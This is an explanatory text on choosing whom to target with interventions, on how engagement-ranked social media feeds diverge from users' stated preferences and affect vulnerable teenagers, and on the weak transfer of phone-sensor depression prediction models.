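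According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*, choosing customers by sensitivity instead of risk reduced departures by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave increased departures. Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* that the comparison was a simulation based on data from the two experiments. Like the figures for the New York students, these are therefore estimates of what each rule would have achieved.

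### The case for risk scores

Risk scores do not always fail in this way. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* describes a randomised trial in which a large telecommunications company listed some of the customers it thought likely to leave for a phone call. Being listed cut their departure rate by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the trial cannot show whether the same number of calls to other customers would have prevented more departures.

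Sharma and Wilder looked for a broader pattern in five randomised trials. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, smaller kindergarten classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most, people at higher risk appeared to benefit somewhat more, and targeting by risk tended to do better than random selection. The evidence for this is weak because the confidence intervals for the two approaches overlapped in all five trials.

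The Tennessee trial was the only one in which targeting by estimated effect was clearly better than targeting by risk. In the grant and sore throat trials, targeting by risk did at least as well. Sharma and Wilder conclude that the data were too limited, or the recorded characteristics too uninformative, to predict who would benefit.

They then used people's actual outcomes in the effect-based ranking, which no real programme could do in advance. This ranking beat the risk-based one in all five trials, and it usually stayed ahead even after they removed data in a way that biased the estimates. Testing a ranking on outcomes that helped produce it makes it look better, so this result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It still suggests that organisations could gain a lot from better data on who responds.

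Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, defend outcome predictions on different grounds. A good decision does not require an accurate estimate of the effect. Suppose a company wants to send an offer to everyone whose chance of buying it would raise by at least one percentage point. If the true effect on a customer is two points and the model estimates ten, the estimate is badly wrong but the decision is right. They argue that an ordinary prediction of the outcome can be a reasonable substitute for a causal model under these conditions:

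- The outcome is correlated with the effect.
- The outcome is easier to estimate than the effect.
- The organisation only needs to rank people, and has no need to know the size of the effect.

All three held in their example, an advertising experiment with nearly 14 million users. A model that predicted who would buy without seeing an ad was better at finding the people the ad influenced than a causal model trained on more than six times as much data.

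That result supports using predictions to choose whom to target, but it gives little support to targeting people at risk. The model put likely buyers first, which is like starting with the students most likely to file. In the New York experiment, the same predictions produced one of the better targeting rules when the researchers started with those students, and the worst when they started with the students least likely to file. Fernández-Loría and Provost acknowledge that outcome predictions have performed poorly in customer retention, where some offers do harm, and they encourage firms to test their targeting rules in randomised experiments.

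### Putting the worst-off first

An organisation may want to help the people at highest risk even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues point out that this can fit common ideas about need and about who deserves help. Many American cities, for example, have ranked homeless people for scarce housing with a questionnaire that scores their vulnerability. Liu and colleagues accept that such a priority can have good reasons, but want institutions to state it openly so that people can debate the trade-off.

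Sharma and Wilder estimated how strong the preference would have to be by comparing a person at the 75th percentile of risk with one at the 25th. Where targeting by effect worked at all, a policymaker usually had to give the higher-risk person at least 4.5 times as much weight before targeting by risk came out ahead. They describe such weights as relatively extreme, but the weights may be reasonable for some outcomes, because a count of successes treats every success as equally valuable. If losing financial aid would force one student out of college and only inconvenience another, the first student's aid form matters far more.

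Even a very strong preference for helping the worst-off only justifies giving them something that works. Liu and colleagues discuss supervised release, in which defendants await trial at home under conditions that range from counselling to electronic monitoring. Some official guidance would reserve limited resources for the people least likely to succeed. Support may help them, but closer surveillance can also leave them worse off by catching more breaches of their release conditions. Athey and colleagues suggest using estimates of effects to find the people for whom the current programme fails, and then designing a better one for them. For students who have left college, that might mean a conversation about returning, followed by the form.

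### When to use each rule

There is little reason to target an action that is cheap and harms nobody, such as the New York reminders. Athey and colleagues note that targeting them would mainly spare some students unhelpful messages. The choice of targeting rule matters more when help is expensive or can backfire.

Targeting by estimated effect works best when responses vary widely and the organisation has plenty of experimental data. In simulations based on 22,192 of the New York students, the causal forest did best once the researchers had tripled the variation in effects. With weaker variation, the hybrid rule did best, and halving the number of students put the forest at a further disadvantage. The hybrid rule depends on the effect following the assumed curve. If the people with the lowest chance of success responded most strongly, it would rank many of them too low.

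Targeting by risk makes sense when an organisation has no good way to estimate effects but has solid grounds for thinking that high-risk people respond at least as well as others. The cash payments for people about to lose their homes, discussed earlier, may be such a case. Targeting by risk also suits an organisation that has decided to put the worst-off first, provided it has checked that the help works for them.

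A business may also need to consider what each response is worth. In *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, Lemmens and Gupta (2020) rank customers by how much an offer would change the company's profit, after subtracting the offer's cost. A customer who is easy to keep but spends very little may rank below one who is harder to persuade. In two field experiments, this ranking led to more profitable campaigns than competing models did.

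An organisation that does not know which conditions apply can find out with a pilot. It draws a random sample of customers, including low-risk ones, makes the offer to some of them at random, and compares those who got the offer with those who didn't at each level of risk. Testing a rule generally takes much less data than training a causal model, as Fernández-Loría and Provost point out, so a pilot too small to train a causal forest may still show whether to start with the people at highest risk.

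## Social media feeds that take engagement for preference

Social media companies already run the kind of pilot that colleges and phone companies often skip. They show one ranking of posts to a random set of users and another to the rest, then see which brings more people back. When Twitter (now X) compared its personalised feed with one that put the newest posts first, people with the personalised feed spent more time on the site. Because users were assigned at random, we can conclude that the personalised feed caused the increase, but not that people were glad to have spent the extra time.

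The personalised feed ranks posts by expected engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Engagement is a proxy for preference, as spending was a proxy in the hospital score.

### From predicted reactions to a ranking

Most feeds combine many kinds of behaviour into a single score, as Preamble's *Beyond engagement* explains, and weight each kind by how strong a sign of value the designers take it to be. The process typically works like this:

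1. Gather candidate posts, such as recent ones from accounts the user follows.
2. For each post, predict how likely this user is to react in each of several ways.
3. Multiply each probability by a weight that the company has chosen for that reaction, and add up the results.
4. Put the posts with the highest totals at the top.

The score of post p for user u is therefore:

score(u, p) = Σ wₖ × P(u gives reaction k to p)

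Here k runs over the kinds of reaction, and wₖ is the weight for each kind. In April 2023 Twitter's formula used ten kinds, including reposting, replying, watching an embedded video and staying on a post for at least two minutes. According to documentation Twitter published that year, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photos and a 1% chance of replying to them. If the feed gives likes a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 27, the photos score 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47. A post by a politician she can't stand has a 1% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.01 + 1.08 = 1.09. The feed ranks the politician's post above the photos, although she is about four times as likely to like or reply to the photos.

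Even if every probability in that example is exactly right, a reply looks much the same in the log whether she wrote it in delight or in fury. Lingering is even harder to interpret. People may linger on a post because they enjoy it, because it describes an illness they fear they have, or because they always stare at their phones at that time of night. This is the inversion problem again, and the usual formula handles it by treating every reaction as a sign that the user wants more. In Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, the Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein criticizes platforms for treating engagement as a desire for more, whether people engage because they agree or because they are angry.

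If she does reply to the politician, the feedback loop described earlier can set in, with her reply raising the predicted chance of another.

### Asking users about each post

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to find out how far engagement departs from what people want. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every post, including whether they wanted to be shown posts like it.

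The newest-first feed served as a baseline, since a feed may be angry only because the participant likes angry accounts. Both feeds depended on the accounts the participant had chosen to follow, so a difference between them suggests an effect of the ranking. However, users may prefer the angrier posts from those accounts and have no way to request them. The question about wanting similar posts tests this possibility by measuring stated preference, which is what people say they want, as opposed to what their behaviour suggests.

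The researchers expressed most differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much posts in the newest-first feed varied among themselves. Posts in the engagement feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more anxiety (0.23) and more sadness (0.22). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 each). Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. An earlier version of the paper, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published under the same title, gives some of the results for political posts as percentages:

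| Political posts that | Newest-first feed | Engagement feed |
|---|---|---|
| Express anger | 52% | 62% |
| Express hostility to the other side | 38% | 46% |
| Come from the user's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Come from the other side | 11% | 16% |

The last two rows show that the engagement feed showed people more of the other side, contrary to the popular idea that algorithms keep people from seeing opposing views. But after reading the feed's political posts, participants felt worse about their opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

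Overall, participants rated the engagement feed's posts 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest posts. That is a very small advantage for a system that had a large effect on how long people stayed, but it suggests that engagement carries some information about what people want. For political posts, participants preferred the newest posts to the engagement feed's selection by 0.18 standard deviations, so the innocent explanation fails for politics.

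The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users, and answering questions about some twenty posts in a row is tiring. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, and they got similar results when the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tone of the posts. A harder problem is that people often follow accounts they first met in the engagement feed, so the algorithm has partly shaped the baseline. The study also measured reactions to single posts, and those reactions may fade.

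Evidence on lasting effects is mixed. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, cited by Milli and colleagues, found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political sides over periods of up to three months. On X, an experiment with nearly 5,000 users found that turning on the algorithmic feed shifted political opinions in a conservative direction, and that this persisted after people returned to a chronological feed, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026). If a feed can change opinions, later behaviour is even harder to interpret, because it partly reflects the feed's influence.

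### Comparing a feed with its user's values

A post-by-post survey captures what people want at that moment. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, began by asking people what they valued in life, which is more stable. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Their questions used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure.

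A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The researchers estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of being promoted into the algorithmic "For You" feed. This gave them one ranking of values for the person and another for the algorithm, which they compared using a rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

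People's values correlated moderately with those in the posts of accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but their average correlation with the values that the algorithm promoted was −0.15. The algorithm favoured posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for others or for nature.

The overall correlation of −0.15 is weak, and it differed widely between the parties, at −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, they got −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. So the evidence of a mismatch is fairly solid for Democrats, while for Republicans the ranking seems roughly unrelated to their values.

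To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds:

| Correlation of users' stated values with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they replied to posts almost regardless of values, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that clashed with theirs. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but with a weight of up to 27 they could have a large influence on the ranking. The researchers propose a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm shows them more of those posts, and they argue with those too.

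The analysis of personal reactions behind that last step covers only 961 reactions by 149 people, which would mean about 65 replies. There is also a simpler explanation. Likes, reposts and replies across the whole site went mainly to posts that express values more common among Republicans, so a feed that promotes whatever is popular would fit Democrats badly even if they never replied to anything. Epstein and colleagues say that the loop still needs a causal test.

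An audit with artificial users suggests that the loop is only part of the explanation. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model operated each account from a fixed description of an imaginary person. The algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological one. The accounts could like posts, follow authors and read replies, but they didn't write any, so their own angry replies can't have caused the difference.

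X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has nevertheless supported part of the explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a response in which Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that attract attention by making people angry. The company had known that people who replied angrily were shown more of the same. Bier wrote that in July 2026 it multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for posts by friends, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, but the fix is interesting because it doesn't require asking users anything. A reply to a friend is more likely to be conversation than a reply to a stranger, so the relationship helps to show what the reply means.

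### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also ranked posts by what participants said they wanted. For each of the roughly twenty posts a participant had rated, they scored the person's answer on whether they wanted to see posts like it as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten posts with the highest scores. These posts were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed, and contained less hostility between political sides.

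The selection was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the participant's opponents. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed. Participants' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds. A feed built this way could be pleasant to read and still become an echo chamber, where people mostly see views they already hold.

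The researchers found a partial remedy. Many posts had tied scores, and the researchers had first broken these ties at random. When they instead favoured posts without hostility towards the other side, hostile content fell sharply and participants saw no more of their own side than in the other feeds. People may be willing to read civil opponents when a feed includes them. The choice of posts was very narrow, however, since about half had come from the engagement feed. Both rankings only rearranged posts that people had already rated, so neither shows how users would behave after a month with such a feed.

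Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a feed around values instead of opinions on particular posts. A language model scores how strongly a post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values, and weights determine how much each value raises or lowers the post. The ranking formula keeps the same form but uses values in place of reactions. In one experiment the weights came from a questionnaire, and in another people set them with sliders or similar controls and watched their own feeds change.

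The resulting order was almost unrelated to the original. Across 188 feeds, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.06, where 1 means the same order. In the two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell which of two unlabelled feeds followed their values, although this became harder when they adjusted several values at once. This shows that people can perceive the effect of the weights, but it doesn't establish that they would enjoy the feed or that it would be good for them.

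The best evidence on that question comes from a different kind of recommendation. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared suggestions based on what people actually wanted with suggestions based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But they felt the second kind was more helpful and a better use of their time, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that tested the two by counting clicks would have picked the one its users valued less.

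Value-based feeds carry the same risk of isolation as feeds based on survey answers. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that feeds that show people only content matching their values would be "a very scary and dark reality". He also guessed, while saying he had no data, that many people value hearing from those who disagree with them. If so, a feed could account for that, but none of Schwartz's 19 values obviously expresses it.

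### Why survey answers are not the truth either

The survey answers in these studies may also misrepresent what people prefer. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, since saying something commits them to nothing. People who answer a survey may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, or describe the person they would like to be. Someone who says no to celebrity gossip but reads it every evening with evident pleasure may be giving in to a weakness, or may just be embarrassed to admit enjoying it.

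*Ranking by engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports mixed results from companies that have tried asking users what they want. It distinguishes two kinds of content that critics often lump together. Low-quality posts attract clicks but disappoint users and tend to drive them away, and platforms already add measures of quality to counter them. Sensitive material, such as nudity, bad language and fierce partisan politics, often keeps people coming back, and users often prefer it. There may be other good reasons to reduce it, but a platform can't always justify doing so by saying that its users want less of it.

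In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, the researcher Jonathan Stray writes that ranking by engagement helps to keep users over the long term and isn't bad for them in every respect. Long-term use is a better sign of preference than a click, since people have had time to notice whether they regret using the app. But it is still behaviour, and habit can sustain it.

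Ranking by stated preference is also hard in practice. People react to posts far more often than they answer surveys, so a platform would need another model to predict most of the answers, and it would have much less data to train that model. Questionnaires about values also cover life in general, and someone who puts caring first may still come to X for football scores.

Asking users what they want may not produce the feed that critics hope for, even when users answer sincerely and after reflection. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study seem to have meant it when they said they wanted less from the other political side. Earlier research on Facebook found that ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion, which fitted the theory that favouritism is an impulse that reflection corrects. But political favouritism seems to be partly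 deliberate, so asking people to reflect may not remove it.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) goes further than this evidence alone supports. It argues that claims about long-term value need evidence of desires that users, or representative samples of them, have expressed, and that ambiguous behaviour is not enough. This is a reasonable burden of proof, since a company that profits from attention shouldn't be able to cite attention as proof of benefit. It is less convincing as a claim that expressed desires are enough to establish long-term value.

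Platforms can use both engagement and survey answers. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many companies already predict survey answers and use them in their rankings, and that doing so can improve retention. Researchers have also used statistics to estimate what different reactions on Twitter reveal about what users value. The two signals are most informative where they differ. If people keep replying to political posts that they say they don't want, at least one signal is misleading, and the company has a reason to find out which.

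### When distress looks like interest

An adult who argues with politicians mostly loses some time and gets annoyed. The ambiguity about whether engagement shows preference is more serious when a teenager who feels bad about their body lingers on a post.

Reuters' *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025) revealed an internal study by Meta, which owns Instagram. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using the app. The researchers then examined by hand a sample of the posts those teenagers had seen over three months, looking for what they called "eating disorder adjacent" content. This category included posts that displayed bodies prominently, judged body types, or were connected with disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram's rules did not ban these posts.

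Of the teenagers surveyed, 223 often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Such posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others, according to the full Reuters text in the Deccan Chronicle. A wider range of troubling material, including posts that Meta classed as showing risky behaviour, cruelty or suffering, made up 27% of what the first group saw, compared with 13.6% for their peers.

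Several different processes could produce this pattern:

- **The feed responds to distress.** A teenager who is already unhappy about their body stops at a post about bodies. The system records the pause as interest and sends more.
- **The posts cause the distress.** Teenagers who happen to see more of them come away feeling worse.
- **Teenagers look for the posts.** Those who feel bad search for such material or follow accounts that publish it.

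The first two can also form a loop, in which the posts make a teenager feel worse and the feed responds by showing more of them. A confounder, such as age or an interest in fashion or fitness, might also explain both the posts and the dissatisfaction.

Meta's researchers wrote that it was "not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings", and they raised the possibility that unhappy teenagers were seeking the material out. They were right about the limits of their data. Although the survey asked about feelings after using Instagram, a teenager's own account of what made them feel bad does not measure the actual cause, and nothing in the study varied at random.

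Jenny Radesky, a professor of pediatrics at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, found its method robust and its findings disturbing. She thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles psychologically vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content, and noted that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed, not from searches. This makes the third explanation less likely to account for the whole gap but doesn't rule it out, because following an account or liking its posts also changes the feed.

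Another result in the study shows how a feed could do this without anyone intending it. Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch violations of its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. A ranking model can promote a harmful post without classifying it as harmful, because people who paused at similar posts tended to pause at this one. If the screening tools also miss the post, nothing later in the process will hold it back.

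Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the research proved that the company was committed to understanding young people's experiences and building safer platforms. He added that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers saw on Instagram. The company had also announced that it would try to keep teenagers' content in line with PG-13 film standards. These measures might reduce the harm whichever explanation is correct, but they don't address how the feed interprets a pause.

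### Tests that would separate the explanations

Two experiments would go a long way. The first concerns the feed and needs no teenagers. Researchers would set up test accounts with the same stated age and the same followed accounts, none of which ever searched for anything. Half would linger on posts about bodies, and half would scroll past them. Any later difference in what the accounts received would be the feed's response to lingering. Morosini and colleagues used the same logic in the other direction, keeping behaviour fixed and changing the age, gender or location that X could see:

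Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here Y is a property of the feed, such as its share of toxic posts; s₁ and s₀ are two versions of the profile; and π is the way of behaving, which is held fixed. For the Instagram question, the profile would stay the same and π would change.

The second experiment concerns the teenagers. Deliberately showing them more of this material would be indefensible, but an experiment could reduce it for a randomly chosen group. Parents, pediatricians and Meta's own advisers had already urged the company to limit it. Researchers would then compare how the two groups felt about their bodies some weeks later. If only one explanation were true, the results should look roughly like this:

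| Explanation | Test accounts that linger | Teenagers who are shown fewer such posts |
|---|---|---|
| The feed responds to distress | Receive more such posts | Feel about the same |
| The posts cause the distress | Receive no more than others | Feel better |
| Teenagers look for the posts | Receive no more than others | Feel about the same, and may search more |

If lingering accounts received more of the posts and teenagers felt better with fewer, that would be strong evidence for the loop. But the loop also requires that unhappy teenagers linger in the first place, which test accounts can't show. Meta could check that by comparing its viewing records with its survey answers. It could also count how many of the posts came from searches, followed accounts and recommendations, which is probably the easiest way to find out how much the teenagers' own searching contributes.

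### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

An inquest can closely examine what one person saw, though it can't run experiments. Molly Russell, from Harrow in London, was 14 when she died in November 2017. Her depression had worsened into a depressive illness. In 2022 the coroner concluded that she had died while suffering from the "negative effects of online content", as the BBC's *Molly Russell* reported.

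The coroner found that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances led to "binge periods" of material that was about self-harm and suicide or was otherwise depressing. The algorithms had selected and provided some of it without her asking for it. These periods were "likely to have had a negative effect" on her, according to the conclusion printed in The Independent. The finding concerns one child and doesn't estimate how often this happens to others, but it does bear on whether she was looking for the material.

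In October 2022 the coroner sent a formal report on preventing future deaths to the British government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. The report's official page, *Molly Russell* (Walker, 2022), also includes a response from each of them. The coroner's six recommendations included separate platforms for children and adults and a review of the platforms' algorithms. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the companies had to say by 8 December 2022 what they would do and when, or explain why they proposed to do nothing.

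### The American lawsuits and Meta's settlement

Thousands of US lawsuits accuse social media companies of deliberately making their products addictive to children, which the companies deny. In March 2026, the jury in the first Los Angeles case to reach a verdict found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Novak Jones, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). A second trial ended during jury selection when Snap settled with two teenagers, who had already settled with Meta, TikTok and YouTube. The next Los Angeles test cases are due to begin in March 2027. School districts are suing separately, and in mid-November lawyers were still arguing over witnesses for a coming trial (Atkins, 2026, *TikTok Backs School District In MDL Trial Witness Fight*).

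On 26 August 2026, before the fifth day of a trial, a federal judge approved Meta's settlement with 29 states, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026). Meta will pay those states about $12.2 billion over ten years, or up to $17.1 billion if conditions such as similar commitments from its competitors are met. Novak Jones puts the total at up to $18 billion, counting Meta's agreements with nearly every state and territory. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Florida did not join and plans to go to trial, and New Mexico has won its own verdict.

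Much of the settlement limits when and how long teenagers can use the apps. By default, they get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. The settlement also requires stronger safeguards against content that promotes eating disorders, according to AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control*. Meta must tell parents if a teenager repeatedly searches for terms associated with suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but that alert would miss a teenager who never searched for such material and saw it in their feed.

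The settlement term most relevant to engagement ranking lets teenagers choose a feed without personalisation, which shows posts from their connections in chronological order. In that feed, pausing on a post no longer affects what comes next. The option could also allow a fair test of the Instagram question. Meta or the settlement's independent auditor could invite a random selection of teenagers to try the chronological feed, then compare everyone who was invited with everyone who was not. Comparing those who switched with those who stayed would be misleading, as it would have been for the phone customers who accepted the larger plan.

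## Detecting depression from phone sensors

A social media feed can respond to signs of distress without anyone having planned it, but other systems are designed to look for them. Depression often goes unidentified for months or years. Most people carry a phone that can record where they go, how much they move and when the screen is on. Researchers have tried to predict depression scores from these records, hoping to reach people who would not otherwise get help.

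### From coordinates to a prediction

An early study by Saeb, Zhang and colleagues (2015), *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior*, recruited 40 adults through Craigslist. An app recorded each phone's location every five minutes for two weeks. Participants also completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27. Many phones returned too little data, so the location analysis covered only 18 people. Nine of them scored 5 or more, the threshold for mild symptoms.

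A model can't do much with raw coordinates, so the researchers turned them into features, which are numbers that summarise behaviour:

1. Set aside readings taken while the person was travelling.
2. Group the remaining readings into places with a radius of up to 500 metres.
3. Label as home the place where the phone spent most time between midnight and 6 a.m.
4. Calculate summaries, such as the share of time spent at home, how widely the person's locations vary, and how closely their movements follow a 24-hour cycle.

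The feature that worked best was normalised entropy, which measures how evenly people divide their time between places:

normalised entropy = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log N

Here pᵢ is the share of time spent at place i, and N is the number of places. Someone who splits their time equally between home and work gets a value of 1. An 80/20 split gives 0.72, and the value approaches 0 as the share of time at one place approaches 100%.

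People with more symptoms had lower entropy (a correlation of −0.58) and less regular daily movements (−0.63), and they used their phones more. A classifier using normalised entropy alone was right 86.5% of the time. This was the best result among eight location features, and the others scored between 41% and 79%. Choosing the best feature on the same 18 people makes it look more accurate than it would in a new sample. The researchers called their results "very preliminary". *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity* (Saeb, Lattie and colleagues, 2016) then found correlations of −0.43 to −0.46 for similar features among 48 college students.

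Other studies have added features for steps, phone calls, and sleep length and interruptions, often measured by a wristband. Some also count nearby Bluetooth devices as a rough sign that the person is around other people.

### Many reasons to stay at home

Depression can make people tired and less interested in going out, so they may spend more time at home. But people also stay home to look after children, work remotely or recover from flu, and a phone would record much the same coordinates in each case.

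Different reasons for staying home have different consequences for a model. Remote work may have no effect on mood, in which case it only produces false alarms. Chronic illness could be a confounder, as Saeb and colleagues warned in 2015, because it can cause both depressive symptoms and changes in movement. Poverty could be one too, if someone can't afford to go out and also worries about money. A week of bad weather may keep a whole town indoors, whatever its residents' moods. Isolation at home may also worsen someone's mood rather than result from it.

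Even the label "home" assumes that people are at home at night. The rule in step 3 would pick the workplace as home for the night-shift worker who opens a video app at 2 a.m. This problem did not arise in the 2015 sample because nobody in it worked nights.

Comparing people with their own past helps with some of this. A model that does so would flag a sudden drop in movement, but not a remote worker who is always at home. *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues, 2024) treats correlations between people and correlations within one person over time as separate questions. Even with a personal baseline, a drop in movement could come from flu rather than depression.

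### Results from larger and more varied groups

By 2021, companies were already building apps based on this research, though most of the studies had used students. In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the same procedure to 57 students at a university in the northeastern United States and 5,262 users of a mood-tracking app across the country. They calculated 170 location features for each person and trained separate models for the two groups.

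Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with depression above a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.82 for the students and 0.57 for the national sample. In the national sample, demographic details such as age and gender alone gave 0.59, so two weeks of location tracking predicted depression no better than those details did.

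The researchers trained a new model on the national data, so rules learned from students can't explain the poor result. Location seems to have carried little information about depression in that broader group. Training separate models for narrower groups, such as people of similar age in similar places, didn't help either, with an average AUC of 0.52. Müller and colleagues suggest that students at one university share a timetable and a set of rules, so departures from the usual pattern are more informative. The comparison is imperfect because the student sample was small and dated from spring 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting campus life.

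In *GLOBEM*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested models across places and years. They rebuilt nine published methods as closely as they could and used four datasets covering 534 students at two American universities in 2018 and 2019. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of depressed people a model identifies and the share of other people it classifies as not depressed. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

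The 2015 method of Saeb and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 79% in its original study when it combined all the location features, but only 52% on the new data. The three strongest methods had scored 81% or 82% in their original studies and now scored 72% to 75% for symptoms at the end of term. For weekly symptoms, the best method reached only 59%. In all these tests, the models had been trained on other students from the same dataset. When the researchers trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, the best of the nine methods fell to 52% for weekly symptoms.

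Missing sensors or differences in the rebuilt software may explain some of the first drop, but they can't explain the second, because the features stayed the same.

Xu and colleagues also designed a method called Reorder. It trains a neural network to predict depression and, at the same time, to put shuffled segments of a person's four-week record back in order. The second task is meant to make the network learn how one day's behaviour leads into the next. Reorder did better than the older methods on new datasets, but the improvement was small:

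| Reorder's test on weekly symptoms | AUC |
|---|---|
| One dataset held out | 0.575 |
| Trained at one university, tested at the other | 0.524 |
| Trained on one year, tested on the other | 0.542 |
| Same students, a different year | 0.616 |

The last row suggests that differences between people are a bigger obstacle than changes in the same people over a year. Xu and colleagues considered even their best results too weak for practical use.

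*GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a longer collection from one of the universities, covering 497 students between 2018 and 2021. Daily steps fell by nearly half after the pandemic began, and no method exceeded 53% balanced accuracy when trained on data from one side of that break and tested on the other. Some associations still held in every year, with students who had more symptoms sleeping less and unlocking their phones more at night. These were among the strongest associations, but the researchers' threshold for "strongest" was a correlation of only 0.1, and an association can be far too weak to identify individuals even if it recurs every year.

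More recent work has not produced a reliable location-based marker of depression. *Multimodal Digital Phenotyping Study in Patients With Major Depressive Episodes* (2025) compared patients with healthy controls and found no clear association between PHQ-9 scores and any of its five location measures. The estimate for time at home was too uncertain to show whether spending more time there was associated with higher or lower scores. Longer incoming calls were associated with lower scores and longer outgoing calls with higher scores, which would be hard to interpret without knowing who was calling whom and why.

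In one study in the July 2026 review *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, more time at home accompanied worsening depression, but the participants were all stable outpatients and the researchers had trouble collecting GPS data. Another study in the review had only 16 participants.

### How to run a transfer test

A transfer test checks whether a model still works on people, places or times it was not trained on. The procedure is simple:

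1. Decide what the model will face in use, such as new patients, another city or next year.
2. Hold out a complete group that differs in that way, before choosing features or adjusting any settings.
3. Train the model on the remaining data and freeze it.
4. Test it on the held-out group. Compare the result with its accuracy in the original group, and with a simple baseline such as demographic details.
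5. Repeat with other groups held out, and report each result as well as the average.

The easiest way to spoil the test is to put the same person's data in both the training set and the test set. People's routines are so distinctive that, given 50 days of data from each participant in the four-year collection, a simple model could match 46% of other days to the right one of 705 participant-years (a student who took part in two years counted twice), compared with about 0.1% by guessing. If someone who felt depressed in April tends to feel depressed in May, a model can do well by recognising the person and repeating their earlier answer, without learning anything about depression that applies to other people.

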